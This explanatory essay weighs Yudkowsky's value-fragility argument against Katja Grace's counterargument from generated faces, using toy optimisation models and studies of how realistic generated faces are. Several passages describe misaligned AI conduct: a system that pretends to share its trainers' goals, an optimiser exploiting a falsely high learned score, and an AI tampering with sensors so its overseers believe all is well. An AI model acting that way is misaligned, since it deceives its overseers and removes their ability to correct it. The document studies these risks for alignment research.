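# What the accuracy of learned concepts shows about the fragility of human values

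## What value fragility claims, and what it means for a network to learn a concept

Value fragility is the claim that optimising hard for values slightly different from ours would produce a future with almost no value. Optimising hard means searching a very large range of possible outcomes and bringing about whichever ranks highest by some standard. The claim is a premise in one argument that artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe. The argument is that developers may build a system capable enough to determine the long-term future, and that its goals will probably differ a little from human goals. If value is fragile, that small difference is enough to lose nearly all the value the future could have had.

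The strength of this argument depends partly on how large the differences are likely to be, which is partly a question about machine learning. Engineers now get a machine to recognize faces by training a neural network on many examples, rather than by writing a description of a face by hand. The network is a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, and training adjusts those numbers to fit the examples. If a machine could learn human values in the same way, the accuracy of the concepts that networks already learn would be some evidence of how accurate the learned values would be.

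### The argument of "Value is Fragile"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, argued in a January 2009 blog post, *Value is Fragile*, that any future not shaped by goals inherited reliably and in detail from human morality "will contain almost nothing of worth". He predicted that such a future would be dull, but he would welcome a strange one, such as a galactic civilisation of beings whose pleasures and projects no human could follow.

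Yudkowsky's main example is boredom, meaning the human wish not to do the same thing over and over. He imagines a mind that has every human value except this one. It would find the best possible experience and replay it until the end of time. We would consider that future close to worthless, even though the mind would rate every moment of it highly.

Yudkowsky argues that a mind could succeed without human boredom, even though boredom is useful. In the standard AI trade-off between exploration and exploitation, an agent has reason to try new options while it might still find a better one, and after that it does best by repeating the best it has found. This doesn't justify a taste for novelty for its own sake, which Yudkowsky regards as a quirk of human evolution. The quirk is also intricate, because people wouldn't want to get bored with everything. A companion post, *In Praise of Boredom*,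 gives breathing as an example.

Two further examples follow the same pattern. A mind might value the feelings people enjoy but not require that they be about something real. It could then feel that it had made a discovery or helped a friend without having done either. Or a mind might value real discoveries but not conscious experience, so that nobody would be there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky is unsure whether the second kind of mind is possible.

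The post is more limited than its reputation suggests. Yudkowsky grants that many omissions would do no such damage, and claims only that more than one would. The post also illustrates the thesis more than it derives it, since Yudkowsky leaves the full defence to his earlier blog posts, three quarters of them by his estimate. And each example removes a component of value completely, which is a different error from getting it slightly wrong. Grace (2022) made this objection in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, using the example of computer-generated faces, which seldom lack a nose.

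Fragility concerns what happens when part of a description of human values is wrong. It is easily confused with complexity, which concerns how long the description would have to be. Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, starts from the philosopher William Frankena's list of things worth wanting for their own sake, and holds that nobody could encode the list in a page of Python code. The list has many items, and most of them seem to have no simple definition that would separate the valuable forms from the worthless ones. The LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value* compares fragility to dialling a telephone number, where getting nine digits out of ten right does not connect the caller to someone who is 90% similar to the intended friend.

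Complexity and fragility do not imply each other. A telephone number is short but fragile, because one wrong digit makes it useless. A digital photograph takes millions of numbers to specify, but a viewer will not notice if a few hundred of them are off. Complexity is a good reason not to write values down by hand, but a weaker reason to doubt that a machine could learn them. Machines have learned to recognize faces, which have no one-page definition either.

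### Hibbard's proposal and the molecular smiley faces

The idea of learning values from examples is older than the networks that now make it look practical. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, a column for a computer graphics newsletter, Bill Hibbard (2001) rejected the approach of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, arguing that laws are always ambiguous and that a superintelligent machine could look for loopholes in them. He wanted to give machines the right motives instead. Engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire the result into more intelligent machines as their basic values, so that human happiness reinforces whatever behaviour led to it. Hibbard also warned against reducing these values to one number. If a machine maximised average happiness, for instance,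 the deaths of unhappy people might raise the average.

Yudkowsky objected on a mailing list in May 2003 that "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" would satisfy such a recogniser as well as people would. Hibbard replied that any real intelligence builds a model of the world, and that this model would come to equate human happiness with family life, food, freedom, friends and meaningful work. He added that his own simplest pleasure was the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, and that it had never tempted him to replace her with a doll and a tape recording.

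The argument resumed in June 2006, when Yudkowsky circulated a draft book chapter that quoted the 2001 column and asked whether a superintelligence built this way would tile the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied by email that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than any human, and that it would "certainly not be fooled". In *Reply to AIRisk*, a web page from the same year, Hibbard called the scenario contradictory because it assumes that a machine clever enough to control the galaxy could not tell a smiley from a human face.

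Yudkowsky replied that the mistake would not come from stupidity. A recogniser trained on labelled examples learns some rule that fits them. While the AI is weak, it cannot make molecular smileys, so its trainers never see one to label "not a smile". Once it can make them, its trainers' frowns are far outweighed by the vast number of objects that its rule scores as smiles. Even a network the size of a galaxy could learn the same rule from the same examples.

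Nine days later the two came closer to identifying where they disagreed. Yudkowsky distinguished telling two images apart, which any computer can do by comparing pixels, from sorting them into "smile" and "not a smile" as people would wish. He said a superintelligence could certainly do the first, but nothing about intelligence guarantees the second. Hibbard accepted the distinction and agreed that "classify in the same way humans do" was better wording than "recognize". He then made a new argument that, because people agree very widely about what counts as a human being, a sufficiently intelligent learner rewarded for agreeing with them will classify as they do wherever they agree, including on the fact that a molecular smiley is not a human.

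The argument from consensus is better than the charge of contradiction, which works only against a machine that cannot distinguish a smiley from a face. Yudkowsky's imagined machine can distinguish them, but both meet its standard. The consensus argument addresses that case, but it assumes that rewarding agreement on examples people have judged will produce agreement on examples nobody has judged yet. By then Hibbard had also given up hard-wiring. In a 2004 paper, he proposed that the machine keep relearning what happiness is, with human agreement as the reward. Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference, since a machine could manufacture fake agreement as easily as fake smiles.

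In the 2012 *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*, Hibbard held to his main point that a machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity is intelligent enough to learn human values. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, a research organisation for the safety of advanced AI, replied that a machine able to learn human values would not necessarily be motivated by them. Readers still dispute whether Yudkowsky had originally predicted difficulty in getting a machine to learn human values or in getting it to be motivated by them.

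### Boundaries that the examples leave open

Yudkowsky turned his side of the exchange into a general argument in *Magical Categories* (2008). It begins with a story that he had heard in several versions and could never trace to a source. Army researchers train a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. The network then correctly classifies all 100 of the other photographs they had set aside. But when the Pentagon tests it on its own photographs, the network does no better than chance. The original tank photographs were all taken on cloudy days and the photographs of trees alone on sunny days, so the network had learned to distinguish cloudy days from sunny ones.

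The number of possible concepts shows how much room there is for such accidents. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, each either black or white, so there are N = 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible images. A concept, in the barest sense, is a yes-or-no answer for every image, so there are 2ᴺ possible concepts. Each labelled example rules out half of those that remain. After 100 examples, 2ᴺ⁻¹⁰⁰ are still consistent with the data, which for practical purposes is no reduction. The learner settles on one of them because of its inductive bias, its built-in tendency to choose some rules before others.

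Yudkowsky applies this to smiles. Suppose a machine is trained on smiles, labelled positive, and on frowns, cats, a boat and a car, labelled negative. It must later classify galaxies, nanofactories and molecular smiley faces. One rule groups the molecular smiley faces with the smiles and another groups them with the galaxies, and both rules fit all the training labels. The trainers' preferences determine which rule is correct, but the labels reflect only the preferences needed to classify the training examples.

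Training data may also leave out considerations that matter in a new case. Yudkowsky argues that a machine could not learn from pictures of living and dead people in ancient Greece whether it would be murder to switch off the life support of Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose case led to a long legal fight. Nobody in ancient Greece was on life support, so the considerations that matter in her case played no part in sorting the living from the dead, and no learning method could recover them from the pictures. Yudkowsky concludes that the real problem is communicating the boundaries of categories such as "good", which no training data can fully specify. People overlook this problem because they apply their own values without noticing, so a molecular smiley seems to them obviously not a smile.

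The count supports a weaker conclusion than the one in the essay. It proves that examples alone never determine a concept, whether that concept is a cat, a chair or goodness. Yet people and networks both learn what a cat is from a tiny fraction of the possible images, so some inductive biases must suit the concepts that people use. Only experiments can show how well the biases of actual networks suit those concepts, and in which cases. The Schiavo example is harder to answer this way, because the missing information is a moral judgement that people had not yet made.

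### How a network learns faces

A network can learn to detect whether a photograph shows a face. The photograph enters as a list of numbers giving the brightness of each pixel. The first layer multiplies these by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple operation, such as replacing negative sums with zero. The next layer does the same to the results, using its own weights. The last layer produces a number p between 0 and 1, which engineers interpret as the probability that the photograph shows a face. The weights start out random, so at first p doesn't indicate whether there is a face.

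Training fits the weights to labelled photographs. A formula called the loss measures how wrong each answer is. A common choice is −log p when the photograph shows a face and −log(1 − p) when it does not, where p is the probability the network gives that it shows a face. If the network gives p = 0.6 to a picture of a car, the loss is about 0.9, and if it gives p = 0.99, the loss is about 4.6, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses. The training program uses calculus to find whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this over the whole collection of photographs, often many times.

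The function the network computes after training is its learned concept of a face. Nobody wrote this function or can read it directly off the weights, but researchers can look at what parts of the network respond to. Fleuret's course notes, *What is really happening?*, describe networks that recognise objects, in which units in the second layer respond to grids, circles and corners, and units in the last layers respond to wheels, arms and finally whole objects.

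The network described so far is a classifier, which estimates the probability that an input belongs to a category. A generator models how the inputs themselves are distributed and produces new examples that resemble its training data. A face generator, for example, typically turns random numbers into a photograph of a person who does not exist, and its training penalises it when its output differs in kind from the real photographs.

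Classifying faces and generating them require different knowledge. A classifier that only has to separate faces from cars could look for a pair of eyes and ignore ears without increasing its loss. A generator has to include ears, hair, skin and plausible lighting, because a face without them would stand out from the training photographs. But many generators do not classify pictures supplied to them. Saying that a network "has learned what faces look like" could therefore mean either that it can recognize faces or that it can generate them.

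Both kinds depend on the training distribution, which is the range and frequency of cases from which the training examples came. Training lowers the average loss over those examples, so common cases have the most influence. If one photograph in a million shows a face upside down, a mistake on it adds only a millionth of its loss to the average. A case that never occurs adds nothing, and the network's answer to it is a by-product of weights adjusted to fit other cases. That answer may well be right, but training would not have corrected it if it were wrong. Cases that are rare or absent in the training distribution are called off-distribution, and a molecular smiley is off-distribution for any recogniser trained on photographs of people.

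Off-distribution cases can be ordinary. A programming textbook's chapter on *Understanding saliency* describes a network trained to tell smiling faces from frowning ones, and points out a flaw in the photographs. People in them tend to raise their heads when smiling and lower them when frowning, so the network might have learned the angle of the head rather than the shape of the mouth. Testing it on a photograph of someone smiling down at a book would reveal this, but testing it on more photographs from the same collection would not, for the same reason that the spare photographs in the tank story did not.

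Any measure of fidelity, meaning how closely a learned concept agrees with the human one, therefore needs a stated set of cases. The smile classifier could have 99% fidelity on its own collection and do no better than chance on people who smile with their heads down. An engineer who had only the first figure could not work out the second.

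## The argument from generated faces, premise by premise

Katja Grace runs AI Impacts, a research project on the future of artificial intelligence. She thinks the way machines now learn weakens the argument from value fragility. She first argued this in a 2019 blog post, *But exactly how complex and fragile*, and returned to it in her 2022 list of counterarguments.

The 2019 post compares two ways of getting a machine to produce faces. A person could write down what a face looks like and have the machine generate examples from the description, or a network could learn from photographs. Grace expects learning to work much better, and she expects the same for "human flourishing" in a range of scenarios. She compares forgetting to write down that consciousness is good to forgetting to write down that faces have nostrils. A network's learned concept of a face is imperfect too, but most of the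 time she would still call the result "very facelike".

In 2022 the example changed from missing nostrils to a missing nose. An adult writing down human values from memory might leave out boredom, just as a child drawing a face from memory might leave out the nose. Grace guesses that writing values down seemed closer to the plan in 2009, when Yudkowsky published his post, and that people remembered his conclusion without revising it for deep learning. Her evidence comes from thispersondoesnotexist.com, which shows computer-generated faces. She reproduces eight of them without picking the best, and reports that almost none of the site's faces are blatantly misshapen. She once saw a face made of "neon green goo", but thinks engineers could make such failures rare if they cared to.

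Eight pictures can illustrate the quality of generated faces but are too few to measure it well. If all eight are free of gross faults, we can rule out only failure rates above about 31%, at 95% confidence. Grace's general experience of the site is stronger evidence, and researchers have since measured the realism of generated faces properly.

In a 2023 episode of the podcast Hear This Idea, *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI and Whether the X-Risk Case Holds Up*, a host brought up stories about wishes that go wrong, such as a genie that hears "take me to the cafe as quickly as possible" and delivers a corpse. Grace replied that current machine learning is more like a genie that has watched someone make many good trips to the cafe and then does the same.

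### The premises

Her argument can be set out as five premises and a conclusion:

1. The standard examples of value fragility each delete a whole component of value, such as boredom or consciousness.
2. Networks trained on many examples make small errors and rarely delete a whole component.
3. Networks trained this way learn complicated things, such as faces, accurately.
4. Human values are like faces in the respects that make faces learnable.
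5. An AI whose values differed from human values only by small errors would still produce a good future.

Therefore, an AI trained on human values may end up with values that are close enough.

The first premise is true of the examples in *Value is Fragile*. In *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith agrees that these examples are rather specific ways of being "slightly different", but he points out that Yudkowsky sometimes makes a broader claim. Yudkowsky has written that if someone began to mutate an exact 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness, the value of the resulting future would fall off rapidly. The first premise doesn't address that claim, but the second might, because training keeps correcting the network wherever its output doesn't match the examples, rather than altering a specification at random.

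Grace defends the fifth premise at most length. People would probably still disagree about values after any amount of reflection, so "human values" covers a range of possible values. Even one person might reach different conclusions depending on how the reflection went. If an AI's values fell within this range, Grace argues, the future would be no worse in expectation than one shaped by the values of other people. She adds that incentives can keep a wider range of values in line with typical human ones, as they do for most ill-meaning people today, though she expects this range to be narrower for very capable AIs. She doesn't claim to know how close an AI's values must be to human ones, but she argues that closeness is a matter of degree, so proof that alignment will be imperfect is not enough to show that it will be disastrous.

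In the Hear This Idea interview, Grace said that none of her counterarguments was decisive and that her last rough calculation had put the chance of the world being destroyed at about 19%.

### Misweighting, omission and false high scores

A toy example shows how much the harm from small errors depends on what kind of errors they are. Suppose a planner has a budget of 1 and spends a on one good and b on another, and the true value of the result is √a + √b. The square roots mean that each extra unit of a good adds less than the one before. The best plan is an even split, a = b = 0.5, which is worth 2√0.5 = √2, or about 1.414. But the planner doesn't see the true value and instead maximises a learned score, which is a number that a trained network gives to each plan.

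Suppose first that the network has misweighted one of the goods, so that the learned score is √a + 0.9√b. At the maximum, moving a little money from one good to the other must leave the score unchanged:

1/(2√a) = 0.9/(2√b), so b = 0.81a.

Since a + b = 1, a is 1/1.81, or about 0.552, and b is about 0.448. The true value of this plan is 0.743 + 0.669 = 1.412, which is 0.14% below the best possible. The loss is tiny because true value is almost flat near its peak. The loss grows faster than the error in the weight. A weight of 0.8 loses 0.6%, and a weight of 0.5 loses 5%.

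The square roots help but aren't essential. Suppose every component of value is positive and the learned score gives each one between 90% and 100% of its proper weight. Then the best plan scores at least 90% of its true value. The chosen plan scores at least as high as the best plan, and its true value is at least its score. So the planner loses at most 10% of the best plan's true value.

This guarantee disappears when value includes harms. An activity that produces 10 units of good and 10.5 units of harm is worth −0.5. If the learned score gives harm only 90% of its weight, the activity scores 10 − 9.45 = +0.55, and the planner will do as much of it as possible.

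Now suppose the network has left out b, so that the learned score is √a. The planner spends everything on a and gets a true value of 1, which is 29% below the maximum. The harm from an omission depends on how the goods combine. If the true value were √(ab), each good would be worthless without the other. The even split would still be best, with a value of 0.5, but a planner that ignored b would get √(1 × 0) = 0. Yudkowsky's examples, in which a future full of pleasure but without variety or consciousness is worth almost nothing, assume something close to this second formula.

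Even with that formula, a small misweighting does little damage. If the learned score gives b 90% of its proper exponent, the planner spends 52.6% of the budget on a instead of 50%, and again loses only 0.14% of the value. So value can be extremely sensitive to an omission even when a small misweighting barely affects it. This supports Grace's complaint that Yudkowsky's examples imply little about small errors.

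A third kind of error involves neither good. Suppose the planner can also spend an amount c on something worthless, and the network mistakenly gives it 10 points per unit. The learned score is then √a + √b + 10c. The planner buys a only as long as an extra unit adds at least 10 points:

1/(2√a) = 10, so √a = 1/20 and a = 1/400.

The same is true of b, and the other 99.5% of the budget goes to c. The true value is 1/20 + 1/20 = 0.1, a loss of 93%. The network has given c a false high score, meaning a high score for something that lacks the quality being scored.

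A false high score is not always harmful. If the network gave c only 0.7 points per unit, the planner would choose none of it, because at the even split another unit of a or b adds slightly more. And if the planner could obtain no more than 0.01 of c, the loss would be about 0.5%, even at 10 points per unit. The damage depends on how high the mistaken score is, how strongly the planner selects for high scores, and what it can make. Similarly, the AI in Yudkowsky's story about molecular smileys can do no harm with its mistaken rule until it can manufacture them.

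Grace's argument covers the first two kinds of error. Grace argues that networks rarely make omissions and that their errors are small ones, such as misweighting. The argument doesn't cover false high scores, because a generator's ordinary output doesn't show what a network would score highly outside the range of its training. If none of the training plans included any c, the faulty score in the example would match true value on all of them.

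This also answers, at least in principle, a challenge in Grace's 2022 post. She asks what set of values could be close enough to human values to survive a lot of training and yet be "an absolute disaster". She wonders whether it would be a slightly different concept of justice, or a little more weight on satisfaction relative to joy. Her argument handles mild errors like these well, but a score with a term like 10c would be a disaster that training did nothing to remove. Whether real networks contain such terms is an empirical question that the example doesn't settle, and the 10 points per unit were chosen to make the loss large.

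### Whether one number can measure the distance between values

Grace uses d for the distance between the goals an AI ends up with and the human goals its trainers were aiming at. She sees two reasons d might be large. A finite set of examples never determines the right function exactly, and training might accidentally produce a system that understands its situation and only pretends to share its trainers' goals, in which case its real goals could be almost anything. If developers avoid producing such a system, she thinks d could well be very small, and more data would shrink it further. She adds that people also learn many of their values from examples, so the errors of machine learning may be about as large as the existing differences between people.

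In a recorded conversation with Ronny Fernandez about the 2022 post, Ege Erdil objected to this use of a single number. Erdil argued that if two sets of values differ in any way that matters, they will differ enormously about some possible world. Fernandez replied that he could still define d sensibly by comparing two universes, one that he had arranged to suit his own values as well as possible and one that someone else had arranged to suit theirs. He would judge both by his own values and subtract one result from the other. Erdil accepted that this gives a number, but expected it to be very large for any real difference in values, even the difference between the two of them. Fernandez agreed, but guessed that the gap between himself and a random person would be even larger.

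The budget example shows how much depends on the choice of measure. The table compares the three faulty scores by their average disagreement with true value over familiar plans (every division of the budget between a and b, with no c), by their largest disagreement over all plans, and by Fernandez's measure.

| Error in the learned score | Average disagreement on familiar plans | Largest disagreement on any plan | True value lost, out of 1.414 |
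|---|---|---|---|
| b weighted at 0.9 | 0.067 | 0.1 | 0.002 |
| b omitted | 0.667 | 1 | 0.414 |
| Worthless c scored at 10 per unit | 0 | 10 | 1.314 |

On familiar plans, the score with the false term is perfect and the misweighted one is slightly off. After full optimisation, the score with the false term loses over 600 times as much value as the misweighted one. Training and testing measure something like the average disagreement, so "d gets smaller with more data" is a safe claim about that column but not about the last one. Fernandez's measure captures what matters, but nobody can use it as evidence, because anyone who knew that this distance was small would already know that the AI would produce a good future. The measure also depends on what the optimiser can do. Capping c at 0.01 cuts the loss in the bottom row from 1.314 to 0.007 without changing the learned score.

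Two AI safety researchers, Jenner and Treutlein (2022), base their reply in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* on the largest disagreement between the learned score and true value. They concede that Grace is right if "small" means that the two never differ by more than some small amount ε for any outcome. The highest-scoring outcome is then worth at most 2ε less than the best outcome. This is because the best outcome scores at least its true value minus ε, the highest-scoring outcome scores at least as high, and that outcome's true value is at least its score minus ε. Small differences of this kind are therefore harmless even under extreme optimisation.

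Jenner and Treutlein instead expect a learned score to be nearly perfect in simple cases, such as situations people can easily understand, and completely wrong in some others. Their main example is an AI that tampers with sensors so that its overseers believe all is well. A score trained on the overseers' judgements could be right in almost every normal situation and still rate the tampering highly. On this view, human values are fragile to large errors in some situations, even though they are robust to small errors across all of them.

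Their distinction also weakens the comparison with differences between people. Jenner and Treutlein think that people's values mostly differ by small amounts across all cases, and that everyone would dislike the tampering if they knew about it. If so, the variety of human values is little evidence about errors that no human would make. But this is hard to reconcile with the conversation between Erdil and Fernandez, who both expected a large loss even between two people. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be happy with a future that repeats the best experience for ever, or with life in a machine that simulates perfect experiences, and Yudkowsky uses both as examples of nearly worthless futures. If any slight difference in values is ruinous under extreme optimisation, then most people's values are ruinous by one another's standards. Carlsmith doesn't believe that most people's would be, and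 suggests that wherever value fragility doesn't apply between people, the reasons may help show how far it applies to AIs. Nobody has measured the loss in either case.

The highest-rated comment on Grace's 2019 post raised an earlier difficulty: "distance" has no meaning until someone says how to measure it. Things that people consider nearly identical may be far apart in a network's internal representation, and vice versa. The commenter thought that value might not be very fragile when distance is measured in human concepts, but that it certainly is under many mathematically simple measures, and that nobody knows how to write down the human measure.

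Another reader replied that machine learning provides a good measure of similarity, and that learned rules work for vision and speech, where simple hand-written ones would also be fragile. The first commenter answered that a network learns whatever similarities help it predict its data, that these need not be the ones people care about, and that nobody could reliably check whether they are. By the end they were largely answering different questions. The reader was predicting how well networks will match human concepts, while the first commenter wanted a way to verify the match before relying on it. A well-supported prediction is useful for estimating the risk from AI even without a guarantee, but the lack of any way to check is a serious problem when deciding whether to give a particular system a great deal of power.

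### Which premises the objections attack

Few critics dispute the first premise. But there is evidence that networks misjudge unusual or deliberately altered inputs. This counts against the second and third premises, because it suggests that the networks' errors are small, and their concepts accurate, only on familiar cases.

The fourth premise is that values are like faces in the relevant respects. One objection is that people can tell at a glance whether a picture shows a face but often can't tell whether an outcome is good. If the people supplying the examples make mistakes, a network can learn those mistakes perfectly.

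Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, disputes the fifth premise by arguing that the image a network rates as most face-like would not look like a face. An error too rare to show up in ordinary samples could then determine what a powerful optimiser produces. Grace replies in the podcast that people would presumably use the outputs that look right, not the maximised ones. This defends the premise by denying that anyone has to search for whatever scores highest on the learned values.

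One objection is that an AI could learn human values accurately without being motivated to act on them. This is compatible with everything Grace says about accuracy.

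## How accurate learned faces, styles and everyday concepts are on familiar cases

Grace's third premise is that networks learn complicated things, such as faces, accurately. Psychologists test this by mixing generated faces with photographs and asking people which are real. If a generator had learned the distribution of photographs perfectly, people would call its faces real as often as they called photographs real.

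### How often people take generated faces for real ones

Miller, Steward and colleagues (2023), in *AI Hyperrealism*, used faces from StyleGAN2, a generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN, one network produces images, a second classifies images as real or generated, and training adjusts the first to produce images that the second classifies as real. Each of 124 White American adults saw 50 generated and 50 real White faces, one at a time. They judged 65.9% of the generated faces and 51.1% of the real ones to be human.

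This is a form of inaccuracy, because it means the generated faces differed from the photographs in some way that people noticed and misread. Miller and colleagues asked another 610 people to rate the same faces for qualities such as symmetry and memorability. The raters found the generated faces more average, familiar and attractive than the real ones, and less memorable. A machine-learning model using only these ratings could tell generated faces from real ones with 94% accuracy.

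The result also depended on which faces were common in training. About 69% of StyleGAN2's training faces were White. Miller and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment that used a more varied set of faces, and found that people had judged generated White faces to be human more often than photographs of White people (69.5% against 52.2%). For other faces there was almost no difference (50.5% against 51.3%).

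Newer studies use diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in small steps until an image is left. Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, gave ChatGPT 96 photographs and asked for a fictional person to match each one, with the same background, lighting, gender and ethnicity. They then adjusted the brightness and blur of the results to match the photographs. When 110 people sorted real from generated, their accuracy was 43%, worse than guessing. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, used Adobe Firefly, a commercial diffusion model, but their 172 participants classified 65.5% of the faces correctly.

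| Experiment | Source of generated faces | Participants | Generated faces judged real | Photographs judged real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | StyleGAN2 | 124 | 66% | 51% |
| Kramer and colleagues, invented people | ChatGPT | 110 | 80% | 62% |
| Kramer and colleagues, celebrities | ChatGPT | 115 | 68% | 70% |
| Ivory and colleagues | Adobe Firefly | 172 | 43% | 74% |

The figures for ChatGPT are estimates from a statistical model of the responses.

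Participants may have spotted the Firefly faces more often partly because Ivory and colleagues first showed them labelled examples and gave them feedback on a few trials. *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) found that this kind of practice makes a large difference. Untrained people recruited online caught 31% of the faces made by StyleGAN3, a later GAN, while a separate group caught 51% after about five minutes of training on typical flaws. Super-recognisers, who are exceptionally good at recognising faces, caught 41% without training and 64% with it.

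But practice probably doesn't explain everything. Lancaster University's *AI faces trusted more than faces of real people warn researchers* describes the study, led by Alexis McGuire, that the Firefly faces came from. The study's 169 participants classified 58.4% of faces correctly and found the diffusion faces less realistic than the older GAN faces, so realism has not risen steadily from one kind of generator to the next. Grace's premise still holds up well for ordinary front-facing portraits, since untrained viewers seldom do much better than chance.

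### Particular people, typical faces and artistic styles

A picture of a celebrity is a stricter test than a picture of an invented person, because viewers know what the face should look like. Kramer and colleagues gave ChatGPT photographs of 100 celebrities and asked for a new image of each in a different pose. Participants trying to spot the fakes were right 52% of the time, statistically no better than chance. Knowing the celebrity well did not help. The estimated detection rate was 34% for the least familiar faces and 29% for the most familiar.

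But the likenesses were not perfect. When Kramer and colleagues displayed two real photographs of the celebrity beside each picture, a new group caught 56% of the fakes, compared with 32% without the photographs. So the images contained errors that people could see by comparison but not from memory. ChatGPT also had a photograph to work from, so it is unclear how much it had learned about each celebrity beforehand.

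Fidelity can also mean matching people's judgements of which examples are typical. *Too good to be true* (Dunn, White and colleagues, 2026) used networks trained to identify faces, which in effect place similar faces close together, with the average face in the middle. Generated faces lay closer to the middle than real ones. Super-recognisers were more likely to call a face artificial if it lay near the middle, but other participants showed no such pattern, so this measure of typicality helped predict only the super-recognisers' judgements.

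Ivory and Nightingale (2026), in *Face Averageness as a Predictor of Perceived Realism and Trustworthiness*, tested a simpler measure of typicality. They located 478 landmarks on each of 1,200 faces and measured how far each face was from the average real face of the same gender and ethnic group. StyleGAN2 and Firefly faces were closer to the average than photographs were, but a face's averageness did not affect how often people classified it correctly. This counts against the idea that generated faces fool people because their proportions are average, although perceived averageness may differ from measured averageness.

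Tests of this kind are harder to apply to artistic style. Unlike whether a photograph shows a real person, whether a new picture is in the style of Monet is a matter of judgement. A casual viewer might accept the picture for its colours and brushwork while an art historian rejects it for its composition. Fooling the casual viewer would show that the network had matched that viewer's concept of the style, which may be much cruder than the historian's.

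### What the measures of realism miss

Engineers can't run an experiment on people every time they adjust a generator, so they usually rely on an automatic measure called the Fréchet inception distance. To calculate it, they pass a large set of real images and a large set of generated ones through an existing image-recognition network, which turns each image into a list of numbers called features. They then compare the two sets of features:

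distance = |μᵣ − μ₉|² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σ₉ − 2(ΣᵣΣ₉)^½)

Here μᵣ and μ₉ are the average features of the real and generated images. Σᵣ and Σ₉ are their covariance matrices, which record how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference in averages plus the squared difference in standard deviations. A lower distance is better.

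The formula uses only the averages and covariances of the two sets. Suppose a feature is −1 in half of all photographs and +1 in the other half, so that its average is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. A generator whose images follow a bell curve with the same average and standard deviation would get a perfect distance of 0, even though nearly all its images would have values that no photograph has.

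The measure is still useful for ranking generators. Nierula, Melnik and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond FID*, saved a GAN at several stages of training as its distance fell from 20.8 to 4.7. They showed 20 people 720 of its faces and 720 photographs, each for about a third of a second. On average, people judged the generated faces real more often as the distance fell. But the measure was poor at detecting two faults that people noticed, badly drawn glasses and unnatural skin. Some faces with badly drawn glasses came from stages with a low distance, and some with well-drawn glasses looked real to people even though they came from stages with a higher distance. The recognition network's learned features gave these details less weight than people do.

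Two further measures, precision and coverage, separate the quality of a generator's images from their variety. Both use the same kind of features and a neighbourhood around each real image that extends to its few nearest real images. Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside at least one neighbourhood. Coverage is the share of neighbourhoods that contain at least one generated image.

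Suppose 5% of the photographs show people wearing glasses, and a generator makes excellent faces but never one with glasses. Its precision could be 100%, but its coverage would be at most about 95%, provided the features used to compare images separate faces with glasses from faces without them. A generator that produced one perfect face over and over would also have a precision of 100%, but its coverage would be close to zero. Coverage can be high even if a generator produces some kinds of face far too rarely, because a single generated image is enough to cover a neighbourhood. Leaving out a kind of face that makes up one photograph in 10,000 lowers coverage by only 0.01 percentage points.

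The experiments on people resemble precision in this respect. Participants judge what the generator has produced and never see what it has left out.

### Objects that generators drop

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, found that GANs trained on pictures of scenes leave out whole types of object. This matters for Grace's second premise, that trained networks make small errors and rarely delete a whole component. Bau and colleagues compared 10,000 generated and 10,000 real pictures of each kind of scene, using a network that labels each pixel as one of 336 types of object. A generator trained on photographs of churches produced too few people, cars and fences.

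Bau and colleagues then checked whether the generator could draw the missing objects at all. They took a real photograph of a scene with a person or a fence and searched for the closest picture the generator could make. Searching the whole generator was too difficult, so they searched only its later layers. This made the test easier to pass, because the later layers can produce anything the whole generator can, and possibly more. The reconstructions still left out large human figures entirely, rather than blurring or distorting them, and the rest of the scene looked as if nobody had been there.

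The way GANs learn helps to explain this. A badly drawn person shows that a picture is generated, but a church with nobody in front of it looks normal, so leaving people out is an easy way to fool the second network. A diffusion model is less able to leave things out because its training includes restoring every training photograph from a noisy version, and it restores photographs with fences badly if it hasn't learned to draw fences.

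Omission became less severe as GANs improved. Bau and colleagues compared generated bedrooms with real ones using a version of the Fréchet distance based on how much of each object appeared. The distance fell from 428.4 for the weakest generator to 85.2 for the next and 22.6 for StyleGAN, the predecessor of StyleGAN2. StyleGAN matched the real proportions of beds, curtains and cushions, but still produced too few doors, wardrobes and people. *Diverse Image Generation via Self-Conditioned GANs* (2020) reports that giving a GAN a category label for each image also helped it reconstruct photographs that a plain GAN could not.

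Current face generators show at least a mild form of the same problem. Ivory and Nightingale found that both GAN and diffusion faces covered a narrower range of shapes than real faces. The generators produced too few unusual faces, but this doesn't show that any particular kind of face is missing.

These findings weaken the second premise without refuting it. The church generator left out things that only some photographs contain, and a church without people is still a church. Noses are different because every face in the training set has one. Even low-quality generated faces usually contain the main facial features, as Ramaswamy and Chockler note in *Harnessing Quantitative Creativity to Explore the Uncanny Valley of Synthetic Faces*. If learned values followed the same pattern, a network would be unlikely to lose something present in every example of a good outcome, and more likely to lose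 a consideration that mattered in only a few.

### Extra fingers

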